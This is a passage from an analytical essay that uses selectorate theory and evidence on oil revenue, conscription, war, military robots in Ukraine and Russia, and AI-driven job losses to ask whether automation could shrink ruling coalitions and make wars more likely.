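| Conscript without a vote | No | Yes, especially in wartime | Yes, if many mutiny together |
| Pensioner with a vote | Yes, as one of millions | No | Only in a mass protest |
| Palace guard | Usually | Yes | Yes, with a few accomplices |
| Foreign mercenary | Rarely | Yes | Sometimes, by mutinying or changing sides |

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues define the selectorate without reference to work. A leader may need a conscript to fight without needing his political support, while a pensioner who does no work for the state may still matter as a supporter. A palace guard is harder to classify because his work makes his support valuable. He protects the ruler from everyone else, so he is also well placed to remove her.

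Long before AI, mercenaries let rulers fight wars without their own people's labour. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, cite estimates that foreigners made up about half of the Dutch Republic's soldiers and more than four-fifths of the troops under Swedish command in several battles late in the Thirty Years' War. Small states with enough money could field armies as large as those of much bigger neighbours.

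Replacing people whose work a leader needs does not by itself change W. An elected president who replaces her soldiers with machines still needs as many votes as before, and the former soldiers can still vote. But suppose ten garrison commanders hold power in a country, and its ruler needs the support of six. If she replaces their troops with machines she controls from the capital, the commanders keep their titles but can no longer remove her. Without any change in the law, her coalition shrinks to the people who could turn the machines against her.

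Automation can therefore shrink W directly where force decides who rules, but coalitions in such countries are usually small already. Where votes decide, automation can shrink W only indirectly, by reducing leaders' need for labour and so making it easier for them to change or ignore the rules.

### What stops leaders from shrinking the coalition

*Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2008) extends the 2002 model to cover changes in the rules. The leader still faces a challenger who works within the existing system, and now also faces a revolutionary who promises a new system with a coalition of half the population. Smith gave the formal proof in *The Perils of Unearned Income* (2008).

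In this model, public goods such as a free press and freedom of assembly also make people more productive, which raises tax revenue, and help them organise a revolt.

In the paper's numerical example, which has 10,000 residents, leaders with mid-sized coalitions face the greatest danger of revolt. A leader with fewer than 39 supporters provides under 233 units of public goods, which gives a revolt at most a 35 per cent chance of success. A leader with more than 662 supporters provides over 465 units. A revolt against her would almost certainly succeed, but people are content enough not to try. If a leader with between 39 and 662 supporters considered only them, people would rebel. She can prevent this by cutting public goods to 233 units, so that people cannot organise, or by raising them to 465, so that they do not want to rebel. Cutting leaves her with more money if she has 494 supporters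 or fewer.

Supporters usually object when a leader tries to shrink the coalition, because they do not know who would be removed. Suppose a leader wants to halve a coalition of 100. Each supporter now gets private goods worth 10, and each one who stays would get 16. With an even chance of staying, a supporter can expect only 8, so all 100 have a reason to desert if they hear of the plan. A leader who wants a purge therefore has to carry it out before anyone can react.

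Saddam Hussein managed this in July 1979, six days after he became president of Iraq. He called the country's leading officials to a meeting, announced that he had discovered a plot, which was probably fictional, and named 68 supposed conspirators one by one. Armed guards escorted out those who were reluctant to leave, and the officials who remained cheered. The regime later executed 22 of the 68.

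A threat of revolt can lead a leader to shrink or widen her coalition. If she responds by cutting public goods, private goods make up more of what her supporters receive. Those who survive a purge then gain more from it, so supporters resist it less. If she raises public goods instead, she has to reward her supporters mainly with private goods and the public with public goods. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith describe supporters and the public as two constituencies that want different things. A leader can resolve this conflict by widening her coalition, because a large coalition wants much the same things as the public.

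Leaders head off many revolts before they start, which makes it hard to measure how much the threat of revolt restrains them. Earthquakes help researchers measure this because leaders can't foresee them. A serious earthquake raised an index of mass protest by about a fifth of a standard deviation in countries with the smallest coalitions, but had no clear effect in countries with large ones.

### Income that needs little labour

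Whether a leader cuts or raises public goods depends partly on where her money comes from. In the 2008 model, her revenue is

R + N · r · φ(g)

Here N is the number of residents, r is the tax rate, g is the quantity of public goods and φ(g) is what each resident produces given that quantity. R now stands only for "free resources", such as oil revenue or foreign aid, which the government receives however little its citizens work.

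In the numerical example, each of the 10,000 residents produces √g and pays half of it in tax, and each unit of public goods costs 200. Tax revenue is therefore 5,000√g, and an extra unit of public goods brings in more than it costs until g reaches about 156. Even a leader who didn't care about anyone's support would provide that much. With W unchanged, the figure would fall to about 39 if machines took over half of the taxable work and their earnings reached the leader as free resources, and to below two if they took over nine-tenths.

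The calculation assumes that the machines' output does not depend on public goods, which is unrealistic for reliable electricity but plausible for freedom of assembly. The calculation implies that a leader who needs less labour has less reason to treat the public well, whatever the size of her coalition. The coalition shrinks only if she then dismisses supporters or rewrites the rules.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested the argument on data from 1962 to 1999, covering up to 134 countries. They treated the threat of revolt as growing if demonstrations, riots, general strikes, assassination attempts and revolutions had become more common over five years, a measure they call "primitive". The effects were clearest where the threat was growing and the coalition was very small. In those cases, extra oil or aid income worth 10 per cent of GDP predicted a fall of about a fifth of a standard deviation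 in an index of freedoms and open government five years later.

Oil income of that size also predicted a fall of about 0.02 on the five-value index of coalition size, equivalent to about eight in every 100 such countries dropping one step. In countries with large coalitions, oil and aid had no clear effect on freedoms.

In their study of leaders' survival, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that extra non-tax revenue worth 10 per cent of GDP roughly halved a small-coalition leader's risk of losing office but did not help large-coalition leaders.

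Oil also changed what happened after protests. In countries with the smallest coalitions and no oil, a one-point rise in the protest index predicted an increase of about 0.02 in coalition size over three years. With oil worth 10 per cent of GDP, the same rise in protest predicted a decrease of about 0.01, in addition to a decrease of 0.014 linked to the oil itself.

Work by the political scientist Nicolas van de Walle illustrates the pattern. International financial institutions withdrew their support from Benin and Zambia during crises, which encouraged both countries to democratise. France kept financing the governments of Cameroon and Côte d'Ivoire, which survived their crises without reform.

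These results give premise 2 only limited support, because income that needed little labour made little difference to coalitions that were already large. However, few large-coalition states have ever relied mainly on oil or aid for revenue. A government that drew most of its revenue from AI would be in a position that hardly any democracy in the data has experienced.

Oilfields may also differ from AI in how easily their owners can move them. Von Knebel reviews the argument that rich people accept democracy more readily when they can take their wealth abroad, since voters then cannot tax it heavily. Owners cannot move an oilfield, but researchers disagree about whether data and computing power are similar enough to oil for the comparison to hold.

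### Soldiers and the vote

The best historical evidence that people won political rights when governments needed their labour comes from conscription. In *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018) tested two reasons why conscription might have widened the vote. If governments offered the vote in return for dangerous service, reforms should come during wars and benefit the men who had to serve. If governments feared the soldiers, reforms should come just after wars, when the troops return home, and should include other democratic changes.

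The researchers looked at 1,371 cases, each a country in a year when some men still could not vote, and counted 47 extensions of the male vote to new social classes.

| Situation | Chance of extending the male vote in a given year |
|---|---|
| Conscription, at war | 11.9% |
| Conscription, at peace | 2.3% |
| No conscription, at war or at peace | about 1.5% |

If these rates stayed constant, a state that fought with conscripts for four years would have about a 40 per cent chance of widening the male vote, compared with 9 per cent over four years of peace. Conscription had no similar effect on reforms that gave the vote only to women, who were rarely conscripted. This fits the idea of a bargain with soldiers. Forty-seven reforms is a small sample, but the result held when the researchers compared each country only with itself over time.

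Some governments almost explicitly exchanged the vote for military service. In 1917, when Canada needed conscripts but conscription was unpopular, it gave the vote to everyone serving in its armed forces, including nurses and soldiers under 21.

But conscription was neither necessary nor sufficient for a wider vote. Britain extended the vote to more men in 1867 and 1884 without conscription. According to Onorato and colleagues, France, Prussia and Russia used some form of conscription in the eighteenth century, long before most of their men could vote. A government that wanted a fairly small army could exempt the better-off and force the poor to serve. A government that needed more soldiers than the poor alone could supply had more reason to treat people equally.

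Widening the vote is also different from widening the coalition. Ingesson and colleagues found no link between conscription and transitions to democracy, even right after wars. Conscription did not protect democracies from coups either, and conscripts helped carry out the Chilean coup of 1973.

Germany gave the vote to all men over 25 in 1871, after its war with France, but the emperor still chose the chancellor. This kind of reform enlarges the selectorate much more than the winning coalition, which makes the leader safer. Some rulers may therefore have given up very little by rewarding their soldiers with the vote.

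The need for huge armies was temporary. Onorato and colleagues studied 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000 and concluded that railways, which could move and feed millions of soldiers, did more to create mass armies than the nationalism of the French Revolution. An extra 1,000 kilometres of track predicted about 44,000 more soldiers in wartime. Great powers with cruise missiles, which can strike precisely from a distance, mobilised about 1.3 percentage points less of their population.

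von Knebel cites this research for the link between political rights and mass armies, but the 2012 paper gives it only mixed support. Democracies mobilised a larger share of their people in some of its estimates, but they did not field larger armies.

The decline of mass armies is a partial test of what AI might do. Britain ended conscription in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither took the vote away from the men it no longer drafted. The need for soldiers may help explain why governments extended the vote, but it may not be what keeps the vote in place. But both countries still depended on their citizens' work and taxes, so their experience is a weaker guide to a state that could also do without those.

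### Industrial workers and the fear of revolt

The evidence on industrial labour is thinner. Von Knebel suggests that employers' need for educated workers made public schooling attractive to the rich. But as von Knebel acknowledges, schools take decades to pay off and the gains spread across the whole economy, so a single factory owner had little reason to pay for them. Hanson and Gallagher's East Asian cases also suggest that the need for educated workers is a better reason to build schools than to hold elections.

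The review's evidence for doubting that leaders reform out of fear of revolt is fairly weak. It concentrates on reforms that leaders started or assisted and leaves out revolutions. Its main evidence is that countries with heavily armed citizens are not especially democratic. Libyans owned about 15 guns per 100 people under Muammar Gaddafi and still needed NATO's air power to overthrow him. But strikes and mutinies do not depend on private guns, and the review mentions that Earl Grey, the prime minister behind Britain's electoral reform of 1832, reportedly wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

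Other researchers give fear a much larger role. Ingesson and colleagues note that Adam Przeworski, who studied extensions of the vote in many countries, considered the threat of revolution the main cause. Their own results favour a bargain over fear as the explanation, but only for conscription. The evidence suggests that governments extended the vote for both reasons, but it does not show that the need for labour mattered more.

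The two reasons also overlap. A general strike frightens a government because it needs the strikers' work. Machines that could do that work would make a strike less frightening, but not necessarily a riot or an armed rebellion. AI surveillance could help a government stop a revolt early, but von Knebel also cites a forecast that fully autonomous weapons will become widely available to non-state groups within two decades. If fear of revolt is what keeps coalitions broad, the balance between surveillance and rebels' weapons could matter more than the number of jobs machines take over.

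### Whether war weakens democratic institutions

War could also shrink coalitions even if leaders needed as much labour as before. If it did, a war fought for private benefits might make the next one easier to start. In *War and Democratic Backsliding*, Benmelech and Monteiro (2026) studied 135 armed conflicts since 1948. They compared countries that entered a conflict with countries that stayed out of all conflicts over the same period, using an index that averages V-Dem's five main measures of democracy.

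Countries that entered a conflict almost immediately scored about 3 per cent lower on democracy than the comparison group. The gap widened for eight years, although the median conflict lasted only three, and had reached 13 per cent after ten years. Democracy had been improving slightly in these countries before the fighting began, so the decline does not appear to continue an earlier trend.

Only some kinds of conflict damaged democracy. It declined after civil wars but not after wars between states. It declined in countries with deep ethnic divisions, in countries fighting for the first time in the data, and where the government won, but not where the government lost.

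Benmelech and Monteiro argue that this pattern occurs because conflict lets leaders take powers they could not take in peacetime. Military necessity does not explain it well, since countries that became less democratic during a conflict were no more likely to win it. Governments censored the media, purged judges, suspended constitutions and came to rely more on the military for political support. That reliance could bring more officers into the coalition while voters lost influence.

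The finding is compatible with earlier evidence that wars widened the vote. Ingesson and colleagues studied countries where many men could not yet vote, and found an effect only when conscripts were fighting. Most of the conflicts since 1948 were civil wars, in which a government may regard part of its own population as the enemy. A leader in that position has less reason to reward the whole country for its service, and victory removes some of the people who might have resisted her.

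The result for wars between states matters most for the argument about AI, because the private-benefit wars in premise 5 are mainly wars against other countries. There is no sign in that result that wars between states narrow the coalition at home. But only about 30 of the 135 conflicts were not civil wars, which is too few to rule out a modest effect.

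## Replacing soldiers

A leader who replaced her soldiers with machines would depend on fewer people who might refuse an order or turn their weapons on her. If she had relied on those people to stay in office, her coalition would shrink. Fewer of her citizens would also die in her wars, which would make war less politically damaging for a leader with a coalition of any size. Only the smaller need for soldiers supports the argument in five premises. The fall in deaths could make wars more common even if no coalition shrank.

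Technology can make soldiers safer without removing their ability to refuse orders. For example, a soldier who steers an armed robot from a cellar is in less danger than an infantryman but can still refuse to fire.

| Technology | People who could refuse | The leader's own soldiers in danger |
|---|---|---|
| Infantry | Every soldier and officer | Nearly all of them |
| Remote-controlled drone or robot | Operators and their commanders | Crews near the front |
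| AI that selects targets for crewed aircraft | Aircrews, commanders and a smaller number of analysts | Aircrews |
| Autonomous weapon | The few people who launch and maintain it | Few or none |

### Refusals and coups

A refusal to follow orders stops a leader only if she cannot quickly find someone else to carry them out. In August 1991, Soviet officials who had detained Mikhail Gorbachev wanted the KGB's Alpha Group to storm the Russian parliament building. Its officers refused, and the coup collapsed within a day. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the 38th Army against demonstrators, but the government replaced him and sent the troops in.

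Suppose a crackdown needs at least eight of a ruler's ten battalions, and each has a 20 per cent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the crackdown fails about 32 per cent of the time. If the ruler could instead send machines controlled by one team with the same chance of refusing, the crackdown would fail only 20 per cent of the time. She could also choose the team carefully and pay it well. A $1 million bonus fund would give 100 operators $10,000 each, compared with $100 each for 10,000 soldiers.

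The operators might be more dangerous to the ruler than the soldiers they replaced, though. In June 2023, fighters of the Wagner Group, a private army that Russia had used in Ukraine, drove towards Moscow before their leader called off the mutiny. He needed thousands of armed men to follow him, but an operator who controls a thousand machines may need only a few colleagues to join a mutiny. A ruler who replaces 10,000 soldiers with 100 operators could therefore come to need the operators' support, when she had needed only the soldiers' labour.

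### Ground robots in Ukraine

Ukraine turned to machines largely because it was short of infantry. Livingstone (2026) reported in *‘We don’t have infantry’* that by February 2026 machines increasingly held the country's front line. Ground robots carry supplies forward and bring back the wounded. They completed 7,511 such missions in January and 25,143 in August, according to Defence Ministry figures in Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine’s ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (2026). The August total averages about 810 missions a day along a front of some 1,200 kilometres.

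Some units have gone much further than others. A battalion commander said robots handled about 80 per cent of front-line logistics in Ukraine's Third Army Corps, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine Commander Says Robots Handled About 80% of Frontline Logistics* (2026). *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, says the corps wanted to replace about a third of its front-line troops by the end of 2026. Its commander, Andrii Biletskyi, said infantry now did only a tenth of the tasks it had done before constant drone surveillance of the battlefield.

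A corps that replaces a third of its front-line troops with robots may still need almost as many people. For example, if it replaces 3,000 of its 9,000 front-line soldiers but needs 2,000 more operators, mechanics and drivers in the rear, it needs only 1,000 fewer people overall.

Attacks by robots alone are newer and less reliable. In the autumn of 2026, Ukraine sent 28 armed ground robots against Russian positions near Lyman without any soldiers, and Russian drones defeated them (Axe 2026, *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*). The account came from Russian sources, who said the robots carried grenade launchers, anti-tank weapons and explosive charges (Defense Express, *Russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*). Axe thinks the defeat will matter little, because Ukraine is building ground robots by the tens of thousands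 and a later attack might get through.

Even if a robot attack succeeded, an army would still have to hold the ground it took. Robots struggle with physical obstacles and cannot clear a trench or a building as an infantry team can. The Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* concludes that robots are not replacing infantry, because Ukraine still needs soldiers to clear trenches and hold positions.

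The robots also wear out quickly. A unit commander quoted in *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots "Persian elephants"* (Mukhina, 2026) said that robots near Kupiansk lasted three or four missions, compared with 12 to 15 previously. If that were true everywhere, August's missions alone would have used up about 7,200 robots, compared with about 1,900 at the earlier rate. People have to build, deliver and repair these machines, although most of those people can work far from the fighting.

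Most reports from Ukraine describe remote-controlled robots. In the Third Army Corps' command centre, operators with handheld controllers watch a video feed and fire a robot's machine gun. Software has begun to take over the driving. One robot drove almost 20 kilometres with nobody steering, after soldiers had scanned the route with a laser and built a three-dimensional map (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*). The crew still watched for mines and Russian drones. The manufacturer Tencore says AI has also driven robots on a 17-hour route at the front (Katola, 2026, *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route*).

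A robot is not an autonomous weapon just because it can drive itself. The evidence from Ukraine therefore shows machines replacing soldiers in dangerous places more clearly than it shows them replacing people who could refuse to fire.

Operators are not always safe either. Both armies use drones controlled through a trailing fibre-optic cable, so the enemy can't jam them or track them by radio. So many of these drones now patrol the front that getting a pilot into position has become "a whole special operation", according to Suspilne's *Killzone Donbas*.

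### Russian recruits

Russia also uses ground robots, but it still needs very large numbers of men. It signed up about 327,000 contract soldiers in the first 11 months of 2026, or roughly 1,000 a day, according to budget data analysed in *Russian recruitment slows in November, but costs remain high* (Kluge, 2026). That was 12 per cent fewer than in the same period of 2025, although the average regional signing bonus had risen by 31 per cent to 1.68 million roubles (about $20,000).

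Leaked government statistics put the number of Russian soldiers killed since February 2022 at over 490,000, Cole (2026) reports in *Putin struggles to replenish huge troop losses*. Vladimir Putin has nevertheless avoided repeating the partial mobilisation of September 2022. Coercive recruiting continues instead, according to Eckel in *Russia Still Needs More Soldiers*, and some Russians call it "quiet" mobilisation.

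Selectorate theory offers one explanation for this combination. Deaths matter to a small-coalition leader mainly when they anger people who could remove him. Bonuses attract volunteers, while a general mobilisation would also take men from families with more influence. Ukrainian officials seem to reason similarly. According to NDTV, they aim to inflict about 35,000 Russian casualties a month, partly to force the Kremlin to recruit more heavily from cities and the middle class. But Putin may also avoid mobilisation because it would take workers from the economy or lead young men to leave the country, so one cannot tell from his caution who belongs to his coalition.

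The bonuses are affordable compared with the war's other costs. Kluge's figures suggest that regional governments spent about 570 billion roubles on recruitment in 2026, equal to about 3 per cent of the 17 trillion roubles that Putin has allocated for military spending in 2027. This sum leaves out soldiers' pay, federal bonuses and compensation for deaths, so the full saving from replacing recruits would be larger. But more robots might benefit Putin more by letting him keep fighting without a mobilisation even if volunteers ran out.

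Soldiers also serve as a reserve when machines fail. Ukraine says that it hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026 and that the losses forced Russia to use troops and armoured vehicles for supply runs (Vivdych 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). The number is doubtful, because the Ukrainian General Staff's count for the whole period since 2022 was only 3,213. If the rest of the claim is right, a leader who had dismissed her drivers after automating their work would have struggled to supply her forces.

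### AI targeting and robot programmes

AI can replace people in headquarters as well as at the front. The United States reportedly used it to select targets for its 2026 air strikes on Iran, which reportedly let the military hit an unprecedented number of targets in a short time. Reports of civilian deaths added to concern about the method. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) describe these reports in *Beyond Killer Robots*, a study of public opinion about military AI.

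Faster targeting reduces the work behind each strike, but a military may use the time saved to carry out more strikes. If AI let 100 analysts prepare ten times as many targets, the labour per target would fall by 90 per cent, but the military would still employ 100 analysts. The leader would need fewer analysts if she wanted the same number of strikes as before.

Military planners have often expected robots to replace troops sooner than they have. *Ghost in the Machine*, a 2025 article on the human side of uncrewed war, collects several such forecasts. In 2014 the American general Robert Cone suggested that robots could replace a quarter of US troops by 2030. In 2017 the British intelligence analyst John Bassett predicted that the US military would have more combat robots than soldiers by 2025, but in 2024 it still had about 1.28 million people on active duty. Replicator, a programme the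 Pentagon announced in 2023, aimed for tens of thousands of drones.

Western armed forces have nonetheless shrunk. The British Army shrank by 30 per cent, from 109,600 soldiers in 2000 to 76,950. But this doesn't mean that machines replaced the soldiers, since armed forces can also shrink when they fail to recruit enough people. The American forces missed their 2023 recruiting goals by about 41,000 people, and the US Army met its 2024 goal only after lowering it by about 10,000. *Ghost in the Machine* presents the new weapons partly as a way to make up for shortages of people.

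### Why automated forces still need people

An aircraft without a pilot on board can still need a large crew on the ground. *Killer drones* (Sauer and Schörnig 2012) cites a report that in 2011 a single Predator or Reaper drone required as many as 170 people to launch, control, recover and repair it and to handle its images. AI can now do some of this work, especially sorting images, so the number is a poor guide to how many people future drones will need.

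In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Lindsay argues that this need for people is more than a temporary problem. AI makes it easy to predict things such as whether an image contains a tank, which makes good data more valuable, along with judgement about what to predict and what to do with the answer. Businesses use AI most successfully where they can define a decision in advance and collect many similar cases. War offers few similar cases, and the enemy has a strong incentive to make the next one different.

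Lindsay revives an argument from the 1980s, when the Reagan administration planned an automated defence against nuclear missiles. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising the project because he thought nobody could make its software reliable. He wrote that military software usually became reliable only after programmers had repaired it in the field, and the navy flew them to its ships by helicopter to do so. In a nuclear war lasting 30 to 90 minutes, nobody would have time for such repairs.

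The argument is stronger for some kinds of work than for others. Lindsay wrote that ride-hailing companies could automate routes and bills but still needed a driver's judgement in crowded streets. Driverless taxis have since made that example outdated. AI that repairs software could also do much of what Parnas's programmers did. But the Ukrainian robot that drove itself for 20 kilometres fits Lindsay's account well, because soldiers first had to map the route. An enemy could make that map useless by mining the road.

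If Lindsay is right that AI works best in orderly, well-documented settings, a ruler might find it easier to automate repression at home than war abroad. She can map her own capital, put cameras in its streets and use its residents' records, but a foreign army will hide from her cameras and jam her signals. Premise 3 could therefore hold for a ruler's guards before it holds for soldiers who invade a neighbour. This would fit the argument that AI shrinks coalitions, but the ruler would still need many people to fight a large war.

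A leader who has replaced soldiers with machines could need people again after a war has begun. *Ghost in the Machine* argues that machines make wars easier to start and harder to finish, and that only large numbers of people can settle a war for survival between technological equals. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 with about 150,000 troops and ordered a partial mobilisation seven months later. A leader who expects a short war fought by machines may neglect the people whose service she will need if the war is long.

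### Cheaper wars for coalitions of any size

In *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, Walsh and Schulzke (2018) use the bargaining theory of war to explain why safer weapons might cause more conflict. Armed drones keep their operators out of danger and can strike more precisely than many older weapons, so they reduce deaths among both soldiers and civilians. The side that has drones therefore loses less by fighting, which narrows the bargaining range.

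Suppose, in Fearon's $100 example, machines reduce one state's cost of war from $20 to $10. War is now worth $40 to that state and still $30 to the other, so the number of whole-dollar splits that both prefer to fighting falls from 39 to 29. The states can still reach a deal, and its terms would favour the state with the machines, but a bluff or misjudgement is more likely to prevent one.

How much this matters to a leader depends on how much of the cost she bears. Halving the $20 cost makes war worth $10 more to a leader who bears all of it, but only $1 more to one who bears $2 of it. Safer weapons therefore change the calculations of large-coalition leaders most, because those leaders had more reason to worry about casualties.

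Sauer and Schörnig reached a similar conclusion about democracies. Immanuel Kant argued in 1795 that citizens who must fight and pay for wars will be cautious about starting them. Sauer and Schörnig point out that the same caution gives democracies a special interest in weapons that promise to save money, protect their soldiers and spare civilians. Of the 34 countries that had medium or heavy drones in 2011, 24 were democracies. But removing the risk to soldiers also removes one of the main restraints on wars that a democracy does not have to fight.

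During the 2011 air campaign in Libya, the Obama administration argued that it did not need authorisation from Congress, partly because no American ground troops were involved and American casualties were unlikely. Weapons that put fewer of a country's own soldiers at risk can thus weaken a legal check on its leader, even if the leader's coalition does not shrink.

Wealth may explain much of the early pattern, since rich countries could afford drones first and most of them were democracies. Sauer and Schörnig accept that money matters but doubt that it explains everything. They also predicted that authoritarian states would copy the technology, and Russia's use of thousands of drones and ground robots supports that prediction.

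A small-coalition leader may still have less reason to spend money on saving soldiers. Suppose a failed supply run costs $30,000 if it destroys a robot and $20,000 if it kills a soldier, whom the army must replace. The leader will risk the robot if the soldier's death also does her $50,000 worth of political damage, but she will risk the soldier if that damage is worth only $5,000. Fear of her own army could give her a better reason to automate, but then she would want machines that let her do without disloyal officers, and remote-controlled supply vehicles do little to help with that.

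### Experiments on public support

Walsh and Schulzke tested part of the argument with a series of survey experiments on Americans. Researchers running such experiments give randomly chosen groups different versions of a story, for example varying how the military would carry out an attack, and compare how many people in each group support the attack. Walsh and Schulzke found that drones had important but nuanced effects on support for using force. Walsh and Jared McDonald later found that these experiments may overstate the effect. People who read about a drone strike may imagine a smaller or more promising mission than people who read about a ground attack, which could explain part of the difference in their answers.

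*Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a RAND dissertation submitted in 2023, combines a survey on this question in Russia with a formal model. In the model, major powers confront each other over a third country, and autonomous weapons can make war more likely by improving a state's chance of success, reducing the economic costs of fighting or increasing its political benefits.

Any of the three could change a state's decision from peace to war. Suppose a state has an even chance of winning a prize worth 100, and fighting costs it 40. War is then worth 10, so the state stays out if peace is worth 15. War becomes worth 16 if the chance of winning rises to 56 per cent, the cost falls to 34 or the prize becomes worth 112. The dissertation describes these effects as marginal and treats none of them as certain. It argues that the United States could offset them by improving its own chances of success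 and making its forces cheaper to mobilise, which would make its promise to defend the third country more credible.

Robotic weapons had no significant effect on Russians' support for military intervention in a hypothetical scenario. Moral arguments had the most influence. The result for robotic weapons counts against the idea that Russians would readily support a war just because machines fought it. It doesn't rule out a small effect, and some Russians may have hesitated to answer frankly about military policy. It also provides little evidence about the three mechanisms in the model, since a leader can value better odds or lower costs whatever the public thinks.

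Jungherr and colleagues asked instead about support for the weapons themselves. In January 2026 the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people for them in the United States, China, Taiwan and six European countries. Respondents judged six military uses of AI, three lethal and three non-lethal. Each group ranged from advising people, to acting with a person involved, to full autonomy.

Support was lower for lethal uses and fell as automation increased. Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in all nine countries. Otherwise, people's views depended most on whether they thought AI was generally beneficial, and then on how willing they were to see their country use force. Unexpectedly, people who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military use, perhaps because they thought it would be dangerous for their country to fall behind.

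In *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues tested whether such opinions can change. Their experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China varied what people read about the risk of hitting the wrong target and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Information about risk affected support similarly in all four countries, while the type of enemy made no significant difference. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall. If opposition depends partly on the fear of mistakes, more accurate weapons could weaken it.

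Fully autonomous lethal force is the military use of AI that people like least, and the one that would do most to free a leader from soldiers who might refuse orders. In a country where millions of voters choose the leader, their dislike could slow its adoption. A ruler who answers to a few generals has less reason to care what the public thinks, but the generals may object because their command of troops makes them hard to remove.

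## Replacing workers and officials

Most of the people a government depends on are unarmed. Some pay tax on their wages or keep ports and power stations running. Others are officials, who turn a leader's decisions into tax demands, permits and arrests. AI can speed up much of this work without making anyone dispensable, so premise 3 needs a stricter test than whether people use AI. A leader stops needing someone's labour only if the work would continue when that person refused to do it.

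### When wages stop paying for the state

The Intelligence Curse, which Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine published in 2025, compares AI to oil. They argue that governments and companies have selfish reasons to look after ordinary people, who make them money and can affect who stays in power. A government funded by taxes on wages benefits from good schools, roads and courts because they help citizens earn more. Once AI does most of the work, revenue comes from the companies that build and use it, and spending on people's skills stops paying for itself.

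In 2025, taxes and social security contributions took 35.1 per cent of the cost of employing an average single worker in the OECD, a group of 38 mostly industrialised countries, according to The Irish Times' *Taxes on wages hit 10-year high across OECD countries* (2026). Suppose a training course costs a government $20,000 and raises what employers spend on a worker over a career by $100,000. At that tax rate, the government recovers about $35,000. If competition from AI cuts the increase to $40,000, the government recovers only about $14,000 and loses money on the course. As with oil revenue, the effect should be strongest where the coalition is already small, because a leader who needs millions of votes might fund the course anyway.

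*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al.) argues that this could happen without anyone planning it. Companies and states would adopt AI wherever it outperformed people, and those that held back would fall behind. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume technological progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose influence. That is a large assumption, because workers who see their jobs disappearing can still vote, and for a time many could still strike.

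*When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay on political power after AI, argues that people have power because they can refuse to work. Lorry drivers can halt an economy, and police can stand back while a protest topples a government. If machines make and move the goods, new jobs might not restore this power, even if everyone had one. People may work mainly in care, teaching, entertainment and crafts, and a strike by podcasters or personal chefs would not bring down a government. But the essay also quotes a list of lasting jobs that includes nurses and childcare workers, whose strikes would be much harder for a government to ignore.

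The number of jobs machines take over is a poor guide to how much power workers have lost. Services make up about four-fifths of the French economy, yet strikes in the other fifth can paralyse the country. Similarly, if a port replaces 900 of its 1,000 workers but no ship can leave without the other 100, those 100 can still close it. They are easier to organise than 1,000 people, but also cheaper to buy off. The essay concedes that this reasoning is hard to falsify, since it implies that a democracy could look secure until machines took over the last essential jobs.

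### What votes, property and spending are worth

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report on coups, replies in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people would still own the capital that earns the money. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to human owners. If they earn wages, governments can tax those wages at more than 50 per cent. Davidson accepts that states could lose their incentive to serve citizens, but expects power to end up with a small number of owners, executives and officials. This is a good objection to the idea that everyone would lose control to machines, but it gives little reason to worry less about war, because a few powerful owners and officials could be the small coalition that premise 4 describes.

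The protection property gives people depends on who owns it. Suppose an economy has an income of 100, of which 60 is wages and 40 is profits. Wages are equal, but the richest fifth of households own nine-tenths of the capital. The other four-fifths receive 52 in total (48 in wages and 4 in profits). If AI triples the economy's income to 300, all of it profits, those households receive only 30. If the government then takes half of all profits and divides the money equally, they receive 135. Most people therefore end up poorer if they rely on property alone, but far richer if they can also vote for the tax. Property rights also depend on courts and police to enforce them.

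A reader of *Gradual Disempowerment* asked what would stop politicians from winning elections by promising to share the wealth. Drago and Laine answer that a country that taxed its AI companies to support everyone might fall behind its rivals. They accept that Norway shared its oil wealth widely because it had a strong democracy and a capable bureaucracy before it found oil. But Norway draws only about 30 per cent of state revenue from oil and still needs people to do most of its work. Its success is encouraging evidence that voters can secure a share of the wealth, but it doesn't show whether they could do so if the country no longer needed their work.

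People might also matter as consumers. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) describe two stages. In the first, AI displaces human labour, and consumption taxes may become a government's main source of revenue. In the second, human consumption could shrink as a tax base too. In *The future of tax policy* (2026), a shorter version of their argument, they suggest that governments may then want to tax the resources that AI systems accumulate.

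Consumers help a government's finances only if they have money of their own to spend. If a government pays a citizen $10,000 and the citizen spends it all, a 20 per cent tax on spending recovers $2,000, so the government loses $8,000. A shareholder who spends $10,000 of dividends brings in the same $2,000 at no cost to the government. A consumption tax therefore gives the government no financial reason to keep people comfortable if they own no property.

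The most hopeful reply is that a comfortable life might become very cheap to provide. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the political challenges of rapid AI progress, describes enough abundance to give everyone a life that today's billionaires would envy. Even a leader who was only mildly generous or slightly nervous might then provide for the whole population.

In the earlier illustration with a selectorate of 1,000, the leader with 400 supporters spent about 64 per cent of revenue on public goods, and the leader with ten spent about 2.5 per cent. If the coalition shrank from 400 to ten, revenue would have to grow about 25-fold to keep spending on public goods at its previous level. Growth on that scale is conceivable if machines can build more machines, but people outside the coalition would still have no way to insist on their share of it.

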